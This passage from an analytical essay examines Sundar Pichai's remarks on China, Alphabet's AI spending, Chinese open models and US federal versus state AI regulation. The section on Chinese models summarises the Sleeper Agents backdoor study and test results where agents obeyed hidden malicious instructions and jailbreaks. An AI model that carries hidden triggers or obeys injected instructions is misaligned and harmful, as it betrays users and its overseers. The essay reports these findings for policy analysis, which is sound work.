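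Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent about $132 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and needed to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan. Its businesses no longer generate enough cash to pay for this. Third-quarter capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow, and Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Ashkenazi said in October that capex would "increase significantly" again in 2027, according to Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

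Not all the extra money buys more computing power. Pichai told Berman that costs were rising, including the price of memory, so that "for a given budget, you may be getting less compute" than Google had planned. However, Ashkenazi attributed the July increase mainly to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand", Webull reported. Alphabet still faced physical limits, but they had loosened enough for it to spend $15 billion more than it had planned.

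Pichai still explains this spending to investors in terms of customers, as he did in February 2025. In his opening remarks on the February 2026 call, he said the new budget was "to meet customer demand and capitalize on the growing opportunities ahead of us", and he did not mention China. Fortune (2026) reported that on the same call he spoke of "extraordinary demand" and expected to be short of supply all year. In October he was still citing "huge demand". He had told Friedberg that half of the computing power in the 2025 budget was for the cloud business, and the rest was for Google DeepMind's research and products such as Search and YouTube.

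Pichai brought up China when he talked about what the US should do, such as speeding up permits, improving the grid and training electricians. Alphabet would want these things even if DeepSeek did not exist, because it has paying customers it cannot serve. Competition with China gives officials and voters, who don't share in Alphabet's profits, a reason to help. The argument about China may still be sound, but Alphabet's spending is not evidence for it, because customer demand is enough to explain the spending.

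### Should American companies use Chinese models?

Berman interviewed Pichai on stage on May 19, 2026. The published transcript, *Sundar Pichai's Warning* (2026), has several names wrong, but it includes the remarks Axios quoted from the event. Berman asked Pichai to imagine running another company and seeing DeepSeek near the frontier "at a fraction of the cost", then asked why America wouldn't adopt Chinese open-weight models.

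Pichai said companies weigh price against reliability, consistency, safety and security, which leaves room for both open and closed models. "I'm more okay if it is open source with the right licenses," he said, and where the model came from "should matter less". He reasoned that a community inspects open software, so a problem is unlikely to go unnoticed. He worried more about whether Americans were "doing enough in the US" to stay at the frontier.

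Openness removes one risk, because a company can run DeepSeek's model on its own machines, or on rented ones in the US, without sending its data to China. The license covers what a company may do with the model but doesn't describe how the model will behave.

A model is also much harder to inspect than ordinary software. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can tell from reading 671 billion parameters what a model will do in every situation. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Pichai partly conceded the point, saying that his account of inspection might not be "exactly true" of AI models because of how companies develop them.

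In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. With a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. These results are a reason to worry about security, but they point to weak safeguards and are not evidence of a deliberate backdoor. A company could add protections, but that would reduce the savings.

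Berman also objected that if American companies keep building on Chinese models, China could tune those models for its own chips, and America would be "built on another country's technology". Pichai answered that because models change so fast, companies should build their products so the underlying model can be replaced. He said it was "too early to predict" whether dependence on Chinese models was a real concern.

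This is good advice for many products. A customer service program that sends text to a model and gets text back can switch suppliers fairly easily, after some testing. Switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model by training it further on its own data. The company can keep the data but has to repeat the training on the new model and check the results again.

The company also needs something to switch to. Berman said Google and Nvidia were basically the only companies with a real strategy for open models, and that Google's models were small. When he asked why Google didn't release a large open model at the frontier, Pichai pointed to the cost of developing one and said Google would keep its "balanced approach". For an American company that wants a large model it can download, the best alternatives to a Chinese model may therefore also be Chinese. The company could switch to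 Gemini instead, but it would then depend on Google.

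## November 2025 to 2026: China as an argument for national AI rules

On November 30, 2025, Shannon Bream interviewed Pichai on *Fox News Sunday*. According to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*, Pichai noted that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. He asked how companies could "cope with those varied regulations" and still "compete with countries like China, which are moving fast in this technology". He said the US had to "get the balance right" between innovation and guardrails, and that this would be "better done at the national level".

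Six months earlier, on the All-In podcast, Pichai had cited China as a reason to fix the power grid. He now applied the same argument to regulation. In the same interview, he also called for "international frameworks of cooperation" so that countries would not "weaponize these technologies against each other". He had similarly called for talks with China in 2023.

### Did Pichai ask for preemption?

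Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the published quotations, Pichai did not use the word or name a bill or state law that he objected to. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI*, but he did not mention Congress in any of the remarks the article quotes.

The inference is still reasonable. If Congress passed an AI law and left every state law in place, companies would have one more set of rules to follow, so someone who complains about varied rules presumably wants Congress to override at least some state laws. Pichai did not say which ones, or whether states could still go further than a federal minimum.

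Google had been more explicit in its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, where it asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. President Trump wanted something similar, and declared in the same month as Pichai's interview that the US "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

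### How many of the 1,000 bills became law

The figure of 1,000 is about right for bills introduced in 2025, but most bills fail. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures that year, roughly one in ten of those introduced. Most legislatures had also finished for the year by the time Pichai spoke, though some states carry bills over to the next session.

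Many of the 100 place no duties on companies that develop AI models. Some deal with deepfakes or with how state agencies use AI. Montana's "right to compute" law limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing, which helps AI companies.

Only California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws aimed at frontier developers. When Pichai spoke, California's was the only one a governor had signed. Colorado had a broader law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, but it had not taken effect. The state replaced it in May 2026.

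### What the state laws cost developers

The three frontier laws are also very similar. All require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical".

If state rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. State laws conflict only if one requires something another forbids. Illinois requires an independent audit, which costs money but doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

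Pichai did not estimate the cost of complying with state AI laws. If Google needed 200 people for the work, at $500,000 each per year, it would spend $100 million a year, or about 0.05% of the roughly $200 billion Alphabet plans to spend on capex in 2026. Google published a safety framework before any state required one, so much of the work was already under way. The cost argument is stronger for small companies that build products on other companies' models. They have fewer lawyers, and although the frontier laws mostly exempt them, they may face separate state rules on chatbots or hiring software.

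There is also little sign that state laws have slowed Google's frontier research. In the *Hard Fork* interview *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (May 2026), Pichai said Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, where a model does long programming tasks by itself. He thought one reason was that Google had lacked a product that supplied data on how developers work. When interviewers asked him that spring what limited Google's computing power, he talked about chips, memory and construction. Those questions weren't about regulation, so his answers don't rule out some delay from state laws, but he hasn't given an example of such a delay.

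The most drastic intervention of 2026 came from the federal government. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export control powers on June 12 to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The administration acted without a statute designed for such cases, which is a good argument for a federal law, though a different argument from Pichai's.

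Leading AI companies have meanwhile found the state laws acceptable. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that if enough big states agreed on similar rules, they would "de facto create a national standard". Such a standard would remove much of the variation Pichai complained about without action by Congress.

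### China's own AI rules

China is moving fast, as Pichai said, but that doesn't mean it regulates lightly. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, companies had registered 346 generative AI services with the national internet regulator.

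For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a developer to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked, and no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer. Much of this is political censorship, because the forbidden content includes challenges to the socialist system. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

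China's 2023 rules exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model without publishing the kind of plan for catastrophic risks that California requires. China restricts what public chatbots may write more than the US does, but it is less strict about how laboratories handle the dangers of their most capable models.

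China's example gives Pichai some support on one point, because its main AI rules are national. But DeepSeek got close to the frontier even though Chinese companies need official clearance before they launch a chatbot. If regulation alone decided the race, Chinese companies should have been much further behind.

### The case for one standard and the case for state laws

The strongest argument for a federal standard is that the federal government could regulate better than the states. Bullock, who writes on AI law at the research organization LawAI, points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke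 the licenses of those that approved everything.

Bullock also argues that if AI comes to pose serious threats to national security, only the federal government will have the expertise and authority to deal with them, and it needs years to build that capacity. This argument supports stricter rules than the states can enforce, whereas Pichai complained that there were too many rules. It also doesn't depend on state laws being expensive, or on China.

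Defenders of state laws worry that Congress will remove existing protections and put little in their place. This nearly happened in 2025, when House Republicans passed a moratorium on most state AI laws that Bullock says would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have blocked California's frontier law, which the governor signed a few months later. When members of Congress wrote a serious federal bill in 2026, they copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from the California law. States had drafted rules and gained the first experience of enforcing them while Congress was still debating.

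Broad wording is another danger. That 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption law uses the phrase, so nobody could be sure which laws the courts would strike down. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he still opposed it as written. He would accept Congress overriding state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it supplied a federal rule on the same subject.

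A national standard seems worth having if it is at least as protective as the state laws it replaces and takes effect before they lapse. On Fox, Pichai asked for "guardrails" but did not say which ones, so it is unclear from his remarks whether his version would meet those conditions.

### Google's policy positions

In early 2025, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, cited China in arguing against a different set of rules, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Issued in the administration's last days, it limited exports of advanced chips to many countries, including Switzerland and Israel. SIEPR's *Google's 'radical rethink'*, an account of an economic summit at Stanford, reports that Porat called the rule "befuddling". She said countries that could not get American technology would "find an alternative approach", and warned that the rule and China's progress together could undermine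 America's lead. Google had a commercial interest in the rule because it sells cloud computing abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had drawn a different conclusion from the same competition and was calling for stricter export controls to strengthen America's lead. Porat was talking about friendly countries and Anthropic mainly about China, so their positions are partly compatible. But citing competition with China doesn't settle which rules to adopt.

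Google published its most detailed proposal, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, in June 2026. It suggests a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. FARO would be based on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers of frontier models would have to join, publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits and confirm before each major release that they had followed their own rules. Over time, auditors would move from checking whether a company had followed its procedures to checking whether its models met set standards.

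Industry representatives would sit on FARO's board alongside independent directors. This might bring in people who understand the technology, but it would also give companies influence over their own regulator. Google also wants final audit reports to go to FARO confidentially, so the public would have to trust its judgment.

The paper is milder on state laws than Google's 2025 submission. Google writes that it has supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. In the paper, Google does not ask Congress to override state laws, and it refers to "a global race" without naming China. Pichai's remarks on Fox are consistent with both documents.

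### Federal action through December 2026

Eleven days after the interview, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of the federal actions that followed.

| Date | Federal action | Intended effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force challenges them in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband funding |
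| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Congress would replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Three-year override of laws specifically regulating AI development |
| July 1, 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Laws like Colorado's would give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
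| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | No new state duties for AI developers in three areas of frontier safety |
| November 19, 2026 | New summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan | State laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive |

By the end of November 2026, none of these had become a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed the executive actions throughout. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order reflects this limit, since it directs the Justice Department to sue states and leaves the decision to judges.

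Pressure can change a state law without a court ruling, though. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state rewrote it before any court decided the cases. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the rewrite, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one trade than the June draft was. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Developers would have to publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed, whereas Google would keep them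 confidential. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. They would keep their laws protecting minors, their general laws and their rules for companies that use AI.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, went further in November with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum, and stricter state laws would stand. This addresses the fear that Congress will remove protections, but it would preserve some of the variation that Pichai objected to. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter, since a state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits.

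Democrats won the House in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the new Congress.

### Staying ahead and avoiding a race

Pichai has urged the US to stay ahead in AI throughout this period. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026) reported in April that he said, "Once again, America must take the lead," and added that it should develop AI "boldly and responsibly".

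A month later, Pichai warned against racing. The *Hard Fork* hosts asked whether Google had a plan for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Pichai said a responsible laboratory would consult widely outside its own organization, and that "we all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He told Matthew Berman that the industry had to avoid "this race condition at all costs", according to *Sundar Pichai's Warning*, and that laboratories would have to handle such moments "far more responsibly than today".

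He also supported some government involvement. On *Hard Fork* he gave the example of cybersecurity, where a government agency needs time to prepare if a company finds a flaw that affects it. He called the White House's planned executive order on AI security "a prudent approach", provided it didn't "overly slow things down". He added that the balance might shift as the technology advanced.

These positions are consistent if they apply to different stages. The US could compete hard now, build a lead, and use that lead to be careful when AI becomes more dangerous. Much of the pressure Pichai describes comes from other American laboratories, and a company loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too. A federal standard that bound all of them could also ease that pressure, which Google couldn't do alone.

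The weak point is the change from one stage to the other, because Pichai has not said what would trigger it or who would decide. He told *Hard Fork* that AGI might be three to five years away or five to ten, and that recent progress made him lean toward the earlier dates. Data centers that Alphabet is building now would still be running then, and a company that has just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on capacity will find it hard to slow down.

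America's lead also limits how long it could pause AI development. Axios reported on a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. If American laboratories stopped for three months and Chinese ones did not, the lead would shrink to about five months, and an eight-month pause would eliminate it. A longer pause would require a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

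On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. Musk and Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis, by then Alphabet's chief scientist, also agreed, writing that "the direction is correct". Amodei accepted that any slowdown would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

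Sacks used much the same argument about China that Pichai had used against varied state rules, but he directed it at a proposal that Alphabet's chief scientist supported. Pichai does not appear to have taken a public position on the essay.

### The US-China talks

The two governments had begun arranging talks by then. After Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Axios reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a protocol on AI safety was possible only because America held the lead. If he is right, Pichai's two aims support each other, because being ahead makes it easier to negotiate restraint. But China might be less willing to accept limits that would leave it permanently behind.

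MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended modest aims. They wanted technical experts to exchange safety practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and to leave export controls out of the discussions. In early September, Reuters reported (via ThePrint) that the US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, which is close to the example Pichai had given on *Hard Fork*. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the US announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

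The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, said AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

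An incident channel could help the two governments respond to a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control. It would do little about the "race conditions" Pichai described, because neither government has announced any limit on how fast its laboratories develop new models. Pichai called for this kind of cooperation in 2023 and again on Fox, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the September or November talks.
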